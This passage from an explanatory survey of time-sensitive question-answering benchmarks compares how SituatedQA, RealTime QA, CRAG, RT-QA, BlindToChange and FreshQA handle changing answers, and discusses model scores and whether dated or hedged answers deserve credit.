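| BART, place | 7.1 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| DPR, place | 6.1 | 25.0 | 26.5 |

Adding the place to the question quadrupled DPR's score to 25.0, which was higher than the 22.6 it got when the grader accepted the answer for any place. NQ-Open contains many questions with place names, so the models had seen similar wording in training.

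Adding the date made both models slightly worse until they had been trained on such questions. DPR's score on Start examples rose from 14.2 to 18.5, so it made some use of the date. But on Static examples, where the date doesn't affect the answer, its score fell from 44.2 to 28.8. Adding a phrase like "as of 2020" was enough to make it get a question about the location of Belize wrong. Its overall score fell by less than a point because only about one test example in seven is static, judging by how the separate scores average out. On Sampled examples the date had almost no effect (16.0 without it, 15.9 with it).

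Fine-tuning brought the Static score back up to 39.8 and raised the Start score to 24.9, but the Sampled score reached only 17.2. The models learned to match a date with an event more easily than to work out what was still true some time later.

These results come from 2021 models that are small by present standards. BART and DPR were trained to produce short answers, not to hold a conversation or follow detailed instructions. Current models do both far better, and adding a date to a question about where Belize is would be unlikely to make them answer it wrongly. The leaderboard doesn't allow a direct comparison, because in October 2025 it still listed only Zhang and Choi's own systems. The two grading rules calculate scores the same way for old and new models, though, and a 2026 model that receives the states question without a country still has to answer, ask which country is meant, or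 assume one.

### Old facts and a new Wikipedia

Replacing a retrieval system's documents can give it newer information. To test how much this helps, Zhang and Choi split the questions into those whose answers had stayed the same since NQ-Open was collected and those whose answers had changed by February 2021. For example, the date the United States last hosted the Olympics had stayed the same, while basketball player Jeremy Lin's team had changed.

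| System | Stable answers | Updated answers |
|---|---|---|
| BART, closed-book | 28.8 | 5.3 |
| DPR with Wikipedia from December 2018 | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| DPR with Wikipedia from February 2021 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| DPR with Wikipedia from February 2021, after fine-tuning | 28.1 | 17.2 |

BART and the old Wikipedia did badly on updated answers, as expected, since both predate many of the changes. The 2021 Wikipedia contained the new facts, but DPR still scored 15 points lower on updated answers than on stable ones. The part of DPR that reads the passages was trained on question-and-answer pairs from 2018 and may have been biased toward the answers in them. Wikipedia articles also keep old facts next to new ones. An article on Lin, for instance, lists all his former teams, so a system can easily extract the wrong one.

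If an undated answer key still lists Lin's 2018 team, switching DPR to the newer Wikipedia can correct its answer but lower its score.

### What the human scores say about exact match

The leaderboard also shows that people given the date or place matched the answer key on 57.0% of time questions and 34.0% of place questions. Some of the answers that didn't match were no doubt wrong, but exact match also rejects many correct ones.

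Several published examples show how reasonable but differently worded answers can score 0. The key for Nigeria is "1 October 1996". "October 1, 1996" scores 0 because the tidying removes the comma but doesn't reorder the words. "1996" also scores 0. "First" doesn't match "1st" for Tokyo, and "Brazil and South Korea" doesn't match "Brazil and S. Korea".

Other mismatches are factual. The dataset lists *American Horror Story* as having 9 seasons as of 13 September 2017 and 10 as of 18 September 2019. These seem to be the numbers of seasons the network had ordered. Someone who counted the seasons that had started would correctly answer seven and nine. In the Olympics record, the two stored pairs leave out "Japan and South Korea", which was the right answer from the end of the Rio Games in August 2016 until the Pyeongchang Games of February 2018. Even "Japan and China" was right for only part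 of 2021, because after the Tokyo Games ended that August, the next Summer Games were in Paris.

DPR's best place score, 26.5, is 78% of the human score, but its best time score, 23.0, is only 40%, so there was much more room for improvement on dates. Comparing the two grading rules is more reliable than using either score alone, because the comparison uses the same responses and most of the wording problems affect both rules. The looser rule accepts more strings, though, so a few more answers count as correct only because their wording happens to match.

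### How far "here and now" justifies a bare answer

Zhang and Choi point out that people often don't find a context-dependent question ambiguous, because they normally assume the present time and place. This is a reason to accept answers that don't state a date or place. If someone in Nairobi asks a neighbour who the president is, the neighbour gives a name, and adding "in Kenya, as of today" would be odd.

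Later researchers have often classified the same questions differently. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) treats SituatedQA questions without their context as ambiguous. Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions*, relabelled the time questions by hand and counted a question as ambiguous if its answer varied over time. The disagreement is partly about whether to take the asker's point of view or the model's, since the person in Nairobi knows which country they mean but the words given to the model don't specify it.

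The defence works if the answerer shares the asker's time and place. The neighbour does, but an annotator or a closed-book model may not. For place questions there is, in the words of Zhang and Choi's slides, "no natural 'correct' geographical context", so the defence needs information about the user, such as a location setting or an earlier message. Without it, a model tends to answer for the place its training data covers most. When a question named no country, DPR gave the right answer for an American about eight times as often as for someone in one of the rare places.

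"Now" is easier to assume, but a model can still get it wrong by assuming a date that has passed. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a 2026 blog post, describes how Gemini started by assuming it was 2024 and treated news from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality until search results corrected it. People also have finer conventions than models do about what time a question refers to. Most people would take the question in another post's title, *was barack obama still serving as president in december*, to be about last December. In the post's informal tests, several models didn't seem to make that assumption.

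The tense of the question matters too. "Who is the president of NBC Universal?" refers to the current president, but "Who was the president of NBC Universal?", an example from Piryani and colleagues, could refer to any former president, and the current date doesn't determine which one.

If models assumed "here and now" only where it fits, they would answer some of these questions directly and ask for clarification on others. Su and Cardie tested ten models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and found that the models hardly ever asked. Most models could often recognise 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge ambiguity, but when told to answer, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, requested clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and they asked less when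 they also had retrieved passages.

Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing". "Knowing" is somewhat generous, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The prompt also asked for an answer, which discourages asking for clarification. The 575 questions include duplicate names and vague wording as well as missing dates and places, so the result isn't specific to dates and places. Still, the models asked far less often than those in Sadi and colleagues' experiment, which asked about a third of the time when "this chief" had no referent. This fits the suspicion that models more easily pass over gaps in questions that look complete, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

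The consequences of an outdated answer depend on what the user does with it. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that gave advice based on old exposure limits, which were higher, and therefore less protective, than the current ones. The model expressed no doubt that the limits still applied, so the user had every reason to assume they were current. Pęzik and colleagues also warn that a model with a search tool may not identify such a question as time-sensitive, and so may not search.

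An answer without a date or place is reasonable when the model has the current date and the user's location, and has checked any fact that could have changed. A closed-book model can't check, but its answer can give the date of its information, as in "As of 2023, the limit is…". This adds three words and lets the user know what to look up.

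## RealTime QA and RT-QA: answer keys renewed for each date

SituatedQA keeps its answers correct by storing a date with each one. Other benchmarks test models on current facts and replace the answers as those facts change. FreshQA's maintainers update its answers by hand. RealTime QA posted new questions every week, and RT-QA pairs each question with a program that looks up the answer during the test.

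### A new quiz every Saturday

In *REALTIME QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) described a weekly competition for question-answering systems. At 3 a.m. GMT each Saturday, they posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. For each question, they also searched the three outlets' articles with Google and shared the results. Anyone could submit a system's answers until the next quiz appeared.

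A team that missed a week could still compare its system with past entries, provided the system used only data from before that week's window closed. A search system can meet this condition by using the saved articles, but a newer language model usually can't, because the training data of a model from 2025 probably includes news from 2022.

From 17 June 2022 to 2 June 2023, Kasai and colleagues ran six systems on each new quiz, 1,470 questions in all. Three of the six used a 2022 version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. One answered closed-book, one received passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and one received articles from the Google search. The table gives their scores in percent. For the middle column, Kasai and colleagues replaced one option at random with "none of the above". For exact match, GPT-3 was given no options and wrote its own answer.

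| System | Multiple choice | With "none of the above" | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, closed-book | 44.9 | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3 with Wikipedia from 2018 | 43.9 | 35.8 | 13.3 |
| GPT-3 with news search | 66.5 | 58.4 | 34.6 |

News search added more than 20 points on multiple choice and more than doubled exact match, while the old Wikipedia made little difference. Closed-book GPT-3 got some questions right partly because roughly one in ten didn't need recent information. For example, one question was about the year Microsoft first released Internet Explorer, which it had just retired.

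Kasai and colleagues used Google to answer 300 of the multiple-choice questions and got 96.7% right, so the questions were easy for a person who could search. GPT-3's main difficulty was getting the right articles. In the first six weeks, they judged 52% of the search system's written answers correct, and attributed errors in another 34% to retrieval and 13% to misreading.

Exact match gave the same system only 28.7% for those six weeks, rejecting nearly half of the answers that people considered correct, even though the key was new.

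### A key that lasts about a day

Kasai and colleagues also tested whether dates helped GPT-3. Adding dates to both the question and the articles raised the search system's multiple-choice score from 65.9% to 69.3%. The dates left its exact match score at 28.7% and slightly lowered its score when the options included "none of the above". Closed-book GPT-3 fell from 45.8% to 39.7% when the date was added to the question. Kasai and colleagues suggest that such recent dates were rare in its training data. SituatedQA's 2021 models had shown a similar effect.

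Accuracy also depended on the time of the search, holding up for about 24 hours after a quiz appeared and then falling considerably. Many questions contain phrases like "this week", but the answer key doesn't change after Saturday morning, so a later search can return news from after the period the question covers.

The quiz dated 8 July 2022 included the question "Which head of state announced his resignation this week?", with the answer "UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson". Johnson was head of government, not head of state. On 9 July, the speaker of Sri Lanka's parliament announced that President Gotabaya Rajapaksa, who was a head of state, would resign. A system that searched on 10 July could therefore have given a better answer than the key and scored 0.

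GPT-3 with news search answered "Andrew Cuomo" based on articles about his resignation as governor of New York in August 2021, even though the articles' dates were in the prompt. In June 2022, when asked what the US tax authority had announced "this week", it gave an announcement from January. Kasai and colleagues write that GPT-3 should ideally have reported that it lacked evidence, but their exact-match scoring did not reward such a response.

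All these results are for models from 2022, and the weekly quiz has probably ended. monsoon-nlp copied quizzes from 5 and 12 January 2024 into *relive-qa*, a later dataset that reuses the questions, and noted "ended Jan 2024?" beside the link to the original. The project's GitHub page, RealTime QA, still describes the quizzes as ongoing, but nobody seems to have changed the page between November 2024 and August 2025, since copies from both dates show 78 updates.

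### Recording when someone asked

A benchmark can avoid the weekly work by saving the time of each question with the information available then. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this for 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general topics. It sorts the questions into four classes by dynamism, meaning how quickly the answer changes.

| Class | How often the answer changes | Example | Questions |
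|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Within seconds | Costco's stock price today | 437 (10%) |
| Fast-changing | At most daily | The time of tonight's Lakers game | 564 (13%) |
| Slow-changing | At most yearly | Last year's Grammy winner | 1,007 (23%) |
| Static | Never | A person's date of birth | 2,401 (54%) |

For each question, Yang and colleagues stored up to 50 web pages. The prompt includes the "query time", down to the second, and the answer key gives the correct answer for that time. The key therefore stays valid, and a system tested in 2026 can still answer a question about "today's" stock price from the 2024 data. Commercial products that search the live web can't be tested this way. When Yang and colleagues tested five of them in 2024, human graders judged each response as of the time the product received the question.

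CRAG gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for "I don't know" or a request for clarification. The penalty for a wrong answer is the same as in Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a confidence target of 0.5. Because of this penalty, search can raise a model's accuracy but lower its overall score. Giving GPT-4 Turbo web pages and database results raised its accuracy from 33.5% to 43.6%, but its wrong answers rose from 13.5% to 30.1%, so its overall score fell from 20.0 to 13.4.

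*OKBENCH* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automated the writing of new questions. Its system collects news articles from the previous 24 hours and has GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions about them. A second step discards any question that is ambiguous or lacks a clear date. A run produces about 2,000 questions, and the 2,350 from 22 March 2025 cost $4.21. Because anyone can generate a new set at any time, each set has a signature that records the model, its settings and the time of generation, so that researchers can cite exactly which questions they used.

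The instructions require GPT-4.1 to include "as of" and the article's date in any question about a current state of affairs. One example begins "As of February 26, 2025" and is about the share of GDP that Britain's prime minister had promised to spend on defence. Its answer key stays correct even if the policy later changes, much like SituatedQA's dated answers.

Google's Gemma 3 27B got 54.0% right when given only the question and the options. When Li and colleagues also supplied the source article, most models with more than about 4 billion parameters reached 90% to 95%. As with RealTime QA, most of the difficulty was in finding the right article.

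### A program in place of the answer

News quizzes and saved pages don't work for a question like "Are there any performances at the National Centre for the Performing Arts tomorrow?", whose answer changes every day. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, introduced RT-QA, a benchmark of 320 such questions in Chinese. Each item pairs a question $q_\tau$, which contains a relative time such as "tomorrow" or "the past 3 days", with a program $w_\tau$, which Zhou and colleagues call a workflow. The correct answer at time $t$ is whatever the program returns when it runs at that time:

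$$a_t = \operatorname{Exec}(w_\tau, t)$$

For the question about the Beijing arts centre, the program works as follows.

1. It reads the current date from the computer's clock and adds one day.
2. It opens the calendar page on the arts centre's website.
3. It goes through the dates on the calendar and collects the title of every performance listed for tomorrow.
4. It returns the list, or a sentence stating that the centre has no performances tomorrow.

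Zhou and colleagues show that the program found no performances when it ran on 31 October 2025 and three when it ran on 1 November. Both outputs in their figure give tomorrow's date as 1 November, so they contradict each other. The date in the second should presumably be 2 November.

Zhou and colleagues built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 to write the programs. The agent receives a web address, inspects the page's code, and writes a question and a program to answer it. It then runs the program and compares the output with a screenshot of the page. The agent produced a program for 71% of the cases it attempted, and 96.3% of those programs passed a manual check. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a person needs about four hours to write and maintain one program, but three minutes to check one of the agent's.

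Programs like these stop working when a website changes its layout. If one crashes, returns nothing or gives an obviously invalid answer, a second agent inspects the new page and repairs the code. About 5% of the programs needed repairs during the evaluation, and the agent fixed all of them.

This check could miss some failures. If the arts centre redesigned its calendar and the program no longer found any dates, the program would return "no performances". That looks like a valid answer, so it wouldn't trigger a repair, and the judge would mark correct responses wrong. Rerunning a program also doesn't recover an old answer once the website has removed it, so later comparisons need a saved copy of each day's answers.

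### Eight agents in January 2026

Zhou and colleagues tested eight models each day from 10 to 15 January 2026. All eight had a search tool and a tool for reading web pages. The prompt included the current time to the second and an instruction to convert words like "yesterday" into calendar dates before searching.

Some questions name their subject, while in others the model has to work it out from one or more clues. For example, "Beijing" becomes "the location hosting the HICOOL 2025 Global Entrepreneur Summit". The table gives average accuracy over the six days, in percent.

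| Model | All questions | Direct | One clue | Two or more clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 53.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 41.9 | 46.9 |
| Claude-4.5 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 39.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.4 | 43.0 | 37.4 | 39.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 37.3 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.1 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 | 33.0 | 26.9 | 31.9 |

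In an analysis of more than 7,000 failed attempts, Zhou and colleagues attribute 45% of the failures to poor information gathering, most often because the agent relied on the short extracts in search results without opening the page. Another 20% involved dates. One question was about the exhibitions starting "this month" at the museum of the city where a certain institute opened on 28 October 2025. An agent given this question in January 2026 identified the city as Shenzhen but then searched for exhibitions in October 2025.

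Zhou and colleagues call this temporal confusion and use it to explain why one-clue questions were often harder than those with more clues. They argue that a more complicated question makes the agent plan more carefully and keep the two dates apart. To test this, they added a stricter reminder of the current date on 20 January. Accuracy was then higher on one-clue questions than on those with more clues, but one-clue accuracy had barely changed since 15 January, when there was no reminder (40.2% to 40.4%), while accuracy on the others had fallen from 44.1% to 37.3%. The answers also change from day to day, and only 59 questions have two or more clues, so the test doesn't establish much.

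An agent can also know the date and still give an old answer. On Monday 12 January, one agent had to find the latest numbers in a Chinese lottery. It worked out that the lottery draws on Sunday evenings, but it mistook Monday for Sunday and concluded that Sunday's draw hadn't happened yet. It gave the numbers from 8 January "as of" 18:30 on 12 January, although there had been another draw on the 11th. The "as of" date qualifies the answer but makes it look more current than it is.

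RT-QA gives no credit for qualifying an answer. The judge, GPT-5.2, extracts one final answer from each response and compares it with the program's output. It is instructed to mark any inconsistency or ambiguity as wrong. A request for clarification also fails, because it contains no final answer.

### Finding a change and thinking to look for it

A renewed key shows whether a model can find the current answer. It is weaker evidence that the model can detect when the date matters, because the question or the prompt usually makes this clear. RealTime QA's questions often contain "this week", and OKBench's contain "as of". CRAG's prompt gives the query time, and RT-QA's includes instructions for using the current date. On RT-QA, Qwen3-235B scored 16.0% with a general research prompt and 30.6% after Zhou and colleagues added instructions about time, which people rarely include when they ask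 an assistant for help.

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, measured how often models notice a change that the user doesn't mention. They used two kinds of recent event, the death of a public figure and the end of an official's time in office. Each event changes the facts from $K_{\text{old}}$ to $K_{\text{new}}$. If $A(q; K)$ is the set of valid answers to a question $q$ given the facts $K$, the questions that an update $u$ affects are

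$$Q(u) = \{q : A(q; K_{\text{old}}) \neq A(q; K_{\text{new}})\}$$

This is close to Zhang and Choi's definition of a context-dependent question, with the world before and after the event as the two contexts.

Phukan and colleagues wrote two questions, or probes, for each event. One event is the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare on 5 March 2026. The direct probe is whether he is alive. The indirect probe is a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for an anthology. This request doesn't mention Hoare, but he would have been an obvious suggestion before his death.

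The events come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and date from February to June 2026. For each model, Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect probe only if the model recommended the person in all three attempts without search. Every model therefore fails all its indirect probes without search, and a success with search very probably means that it discovered the change. A response to a direct probe is correct only if it states that the person has died or left office. A response to an indirect probe is correct if it doesn't recommend the person for something they can no longer do.

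The table gives the results for deaths, in percent, when all eight models used the same search tool. "Effort" is how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Direct, high effort | Indirect, low effort | Indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 35.5 | 94.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100.0 | 66.5 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
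| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100.0 | no result | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 31.0 | 77.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 97.0 | 26.5 | 60.0 |

At high effort, the models almost always found out about a death when the question was about it. When the question was about something else, Claude-Opus-4.7 still recommended the dead person in 40% of cases. It did so even though the experiment's prompt gave the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff, and told the model to search if a fact might have changed since the cutoff.

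Phukan and colleagues also tested the models with their providers' own search tools, which is closer to what users get. The median gap between direct and indirect accuracy on deaths was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. The gap was smaller for people who had left office, at 18.7 and 15.0 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest this is because officeholders change routinely, so models check more often whether someone still holds an office.

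The direct probe is also easier because "Is Tony Hoare alive?" involves checking one named person, while the request for a foreword involves choosing several people and checking each one. This extra work could explain some of the gap. But in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort that Phukan and colleagues analysed, the model had made no search that could have revealed the death in at least 75% of the failures on deaths. Claude-Opus-4.7 didn't search at all on 68% of these requests at low effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right about 79% of the time. Failures after a successful search were less common. In one, GLM-5.1 retrieved a report that the quarterback Craig Morton had died but still recommended him to help choose players for a museum exhibit.

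Phukan and colleagues kept only requests where the model's old knowledge reliably leads it to the wrong person, so the failure rates are not estimates for ordinary requests. A model can also largely overcome the problem by doing more checking, as GPT-5.4 did when it rose from 35.5% to 94.5%. Checking every assumption behind every recommendation is slow and expensive, though, so Phukan and colleagues propose training models to judge which facts are worth verifying.

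BlindToChange gives no separate credit for telling the user the date of the model's information. A model passes if it leaves Hoare off its list without comment, but would presumably fail if it recommended him and added that its information was from January, although the user would then at least know to check. On the direct probes, Phukan and colleagues count any expression of uncertainty as wrong.

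## FreshQA: strict and relaxed grading of changing facts

A model that can't check whether a fact has changed can still warn the user that its answer may be old, and FreshQA has an explicit rule for such warnings. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA as a set of 600 fixed questions whose answers the maintainers update. Relaxed grading checks the main answer of each response, and Strict grading checks every claim. In April 2023, the same GPT-4 responses scored 46.4% in Relaxed mode and 28.6% in Strict mode, largely because many of them began "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021".

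### The questions and the update schedule

Vu and colleagues asked researchers and freelancers to write questions that someone might type into a search engine. The questions fall into four classes.

| Class | How often the answer changes | Example | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | The breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping | Pembroke Welsh Corgi |
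| Slow-changing | Over several years | The number of vehicle models Tesla offers | Five |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | The latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award | Dorfromantik |
| False-premise | The question assumes something untrue | The round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open | He wasn't allowed to play |

The test set has 500 questions, originally 125 from each class, and the other 100 are for development. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week. They gave each question an expected date for its next review and stored alternative correct answers to it, such as different forms of a name.

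The classes describe how often an answer is likely to change from now on, which may differ from how often it changed in the past. One question classed as never-changing is whether Virginia Woolf's novel about the Ramsay family is in the public domain in the United States. The answer changed from no to yes in January 2023, so a model trained in 2021 would probably get it wrong. A question's premise can also become false. "How much longer will Brittney Griner spend in the Russian prison?" was a reasonable question until Russia released the basketball player in December 2022. The maintainers can move a question to another class when this happens.

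The maintainers promise updates "weekly or upon request" on the project's GitHub page, FreshLLMs. A copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, lists 54 releases in the 62 weeks from 26 February 2024 to 6 May 2025. The longest gap was nearly seven weeks, over the winter. Releases continued into 2026. *Search From the Start* (2026), a paper on training small models to search, uses one from 21 April of that year.

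Each release is a separate dated spreadsheet, and the page links to the older ones. A researcher who names the release therefore also gives the date of the answer key. Vu and colleagues encourage researchers to use the newest release soon after it appears, because answers can expire between updates.

### What earns credit

In both modes, a response earns credit only if it gives a "confident and definitive answer" or the correct answer "can be obviously inferred" from it. Vu and colleagues illustrate this and their other rules with 15 graded responses, nine of which are in the table.

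| Rule | Question | Response | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a definite answer | How much longer Griner will be in prison | Has "no information to suggest" that she is in prison | 0 | 0 |
| The answer may be obvious without an explicit statement | The language with the third most native speakers | A numbered list with English third | 1 | 0 |
| The final answer must be right on its own | Whether Woolf's novel is in the public domain | "The final answer is To the Lighthouse" | 0 | 0 |
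| Other details must not contradict it | Whether Tesla's share price is above $200 | Yes, it is $120 | 0 | 0 |
| Other details must not mislead | When Lionel Messi won his second World Cup | He has never won one (he has won one) | 0 | 0 |
| Point out a false premise | How often Jeremy Corbyn has been prime minister | "Zero." | 0 | 0 |
| Give a full or commonly recognised name | Who founded Amazon | "Jeff" | 0 | 0 |
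| Give exact numbers | How many books Colleen Hoover has published (25) | "Over 20" | 0 | 0 |
| In Strict mode, every detail must be right | Who won the biggest prize at a single tennis tournament | The right player, but an invented detail about the tournament | 1 | 0 |

Relaxed grading allows invented or outdated details as long as they don't significantly affect the main answer. It also allows badly formed text and answers in other languages. Strict grading rejects a response for any invented detail, however minor.

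Strict grading also restricts warnings that information may be outdated, accepting them only if "it is evident that the knowledge has not changed". For example, a response passes if it dates its information to September 2021 and names Ali Daei as the first footballer to score 100 international goals, because nobody else can become the first.

A response that says the United Nations had 193 members as of September 2021 passes Relaxed but fails Strict, with the explanation that "it is unclear whether the information is still up-to-date". The answer key is also 193, and the number hasn't changed since South Sudan joined in 2011. Under the same rules, an answer of just "193" passes both modes, so the model loses the point only because it gave the date of its information.

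### Four responses to one question

Another FreshQA question is "Who is the latest winner of the Formula 1 world championship?" In April 2023 the correct answer was Max Verstappen. If a model's training data ended in September 2021, the latest champion in that data would have been Lewis Hamilton.

| Response | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| "Max Verstappen" | 1 | 1 |
| "Lewis Hamilton" | 0 | 0 |
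| "As of September 2021, Lewis Hamilton" | 0 | 0 |
| "I cannot provide real-time information" | 0 | 0 |

The dated answer fails even in Relaxed mode because its main answer, Hamilton, is out of date. Each mode gives it the same score as the undated answer and a refusal.

A model is usually uncertain whether its information is out of date. Suppose it assigns probability *p* to its answer still being correct, and if the answer is still correct, the grader finds this evident with probability *e*. The expected scores are then as follows.

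| Response | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | *p* | *p* |
| Answer dated to the cutoff | *p* | *p* × *e* |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Adding a date to an answer makes no difference to the score in Relaxed mode, and in Strict mode it lowers the expected score unless the grader is certain to accept it. For example, a model that is 95% confident that the UN has 193 members has an expected Strict score of 0.95 if it answers "193", but 0 if it answers "193, as of September 2021" and graders follow the published example.

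### Whether an old answer with a date deserves more

The best reason to give the dated Hamilton answer no credit is that the user asked about the present. If answers only had to be true on their own date, a model could add its cutoff date to every response and score well without searching, and the benchmark would measure what the model knew in 2021.

A model's declared cutoff date may also be unreliable. On 9 April 2023, Vu and colleagues got an answer from ChatGPT that gave 24 February 2022 as the date Russia invaded Ukraine, so some of its information was evidently newer than its declared cutoff of September 2021. RT-QA's lottery example had the opposite error, in which an agent presented old numbers as current.

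On the other hand, the answer "Lewis Hamilton" was false in April 2023, while "As of September 2021, Lewis Hamilton" was true. The date also shows the user that a later season may have changed the answer. If both answers score 0, a developer comparing two versions of a model can't tell from the scores that one has started to present old facts as current.

Dated old answers shouldn't get full credit, because a model might then date everything and never search. But a benchmark could still count these answers separately, or penalise only old answers that lack a date. Accuracy could still mean the share of questions for which the model gave the current answer.

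A score of 0 for the Hamilton answer is therefore reasonable as a measure of current knowledge. The UN ruling is harder to defend, because that answer gives the right number and a true statement about its date. Vu and colleagues describe Strict grading as a check for hallucination, and the UN answer contains no hallucination.

### Why GPT-4 scored so much lower in Strict mode

Vu and colleagues tested all their models on 26 April 2023 and graded the responses themselves. The table gives GPT-4's results without search. The last column is the number of responses that passed Relaxed grading but failed Strict, calculated from the percentages.

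| Class | Relaxed | Strict | Responses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 69.0% | 64.3% | 6 |
| Slow-changing | 35.2% | 4.0% | 39 |
| Fast-changing | 14.4% | 12.0% | 3 |
| False-premise | 66.9% | 33.9% | 41 |
| All | 46.4% | 28.6% | 89 |

In Strict mode, GPT-4 did worse on slow-changing questions than on fast-changing ones, which would be strange if the scores reflected only what it knew. Vu and colleagues attribute the drop from Relaxed to Strict mode mainly to GPT-4's lack of current information, which led it to refuse or to give outdated answers, often introduced with its cutoff date. But refusals score 0 in both modes, so they can't explain the drop. The rule about warnings affects slow-changing facts most, because an answer from 2021 was often still right in 2023, but a grader would rarely consider that evident.

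Codex, an OpenAI model that gave short, direct answers, scored 29.6% in Relaxed mode and 28.0% in Strict mode on the same slow-changing questions. That put it 5.6 points behind GPT-4 in Relaxed mode but 24 points ahead in Strict mode. Overall, GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT in Relaxed mode (46.4% to 41.4%) but lower in Strict mode (28.6% to 32.0%).

The largest version of Google's PaLM fell from 12.2% under relaxed grading to 7.2% under strict grading, partly because its responses contained stray text such as end-of-turn markers. When prompted to reason step by step, it fell from 22.8% to 15.4%, because longer responses left more room for invented details. With examples of short answers in the prompt, it scored almost the same under both (20.2% and 20.0%).

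Vu and colleagues suggest using the gap between strict and relaxed scores to measure hallucination. That seems reasonable for PaLM's step-by-step answers, but GPT-4's gap also includes correct answers with a cutoff date, and the paper doesn't separate these from answers with invented details.

ChatGPT also guessed far more often than GPT-4, which the accuracy scores don't show. On fast-changing questions, GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the time and ChatGPT 16%. In Relaxed mode, GPT-4 answered 14.4% of these questions correctly and ChatGPT 10.4%, so GPT-4 gave wrong answers to about 26% and ChatGPT to about 74%. Their accuracy differed by only four points because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer.

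### Search results in the prompt

Vu and colleagues also developed FreshPrompt, a way of giving a model current information without retraining it. It works in four steps.

1. A program sends the user's question to Google Search without rewording it.
2. It collects the results, including Google's answer box and related questions, and records the source, date, title and relevant text of each.
3. It sorts the results from oldest to newest, so that the newest are closest to the question at the end of the prompt, and keeps the last ten for GPT-4.
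4. It puts five worked examples at the start of the prompt, each of which reasons from search results to an up-to-date answer.

With FreshPrompt, GPT-4 scored 75.6% in Strict mode and 77.8% in Relaxed mode, which reduced the gap between the two modes from 17.8 points to 2.2. The number of search results mattered most. The Strict score was 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with 15. Putting the results in random order lowered the score by only a few points. Fast-changing questions remained the hardest, at 59.2% in Strict mode.

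The Strict score rose by 47.0 points and the Relaxed score by 31.4. Some of the extra Strict gain probably came from how GPT-4 dated its answers. The worked examples begin "As of today", followed by the current date, and GPT-4 learned from them to replace its 2021 disclaimer with a date that Strict grading accepts. On slow-changing questions, its Strict score rose from 4.0% to 77.6% and its Relaxed score from 35.2% to 79.2%.

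### FreshEval, the automatic grader

Human grading is slow, so Vu and colleagues also wrote prompts for an LLM judge, which they call FreshEval. FreshEval comments briefly on each response, then marks it correct or incorrect. Relaxed and Strict grading have separate prompts because a combined prompt worked less well.

The Strict prompt repeats the rule about warnings and lets the judge use "common sense or well-known facts" to decide whether something has changed. The sample verdicts are severe. One response stated that no cryptocurrency had a higher market value than Bitcoin as of September 2021, and advised the user to check a current source. The claim about Bitcoin was still true, but the judge marked the response incorrect because it didn't confirm that the information was current.

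Another response reported that, as of the same date, Elon Musk had not bought the games company Activision Blizzard. The judge agreed this was accurate but rejected it because the mention of a cutoff "could potentially confuse the issue". The answer key for this question wrongly gives January 2022 as the date Microsoft bought the company. Microsoft announced the deal then and completed it in October 2023.

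To check the grading, two authors independently marked the same 100 responses. They agreed on 99% of the Relaxed verdicts and 96% of the Strict ones. FreshEval agreed with them on an average of 96.5% of Relaxed verdicts and 96% of Strict ones. Agreement was lowest for Strict grading of false-premise questions, where the two authors agreed on 92% of verdicts and FreshEval agreed with one of them on 94% and the other on 90%.

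These figures show that FreshEval applies the rules much as the authors do, but not that the rules are good. A rater who follows the protocol will always reject "193, as of September 2021". The sample was also small and came from many models, most of which got few questions right, so it probably contained many plainly wrong responses that were easy to grade.

### Scores from 2026

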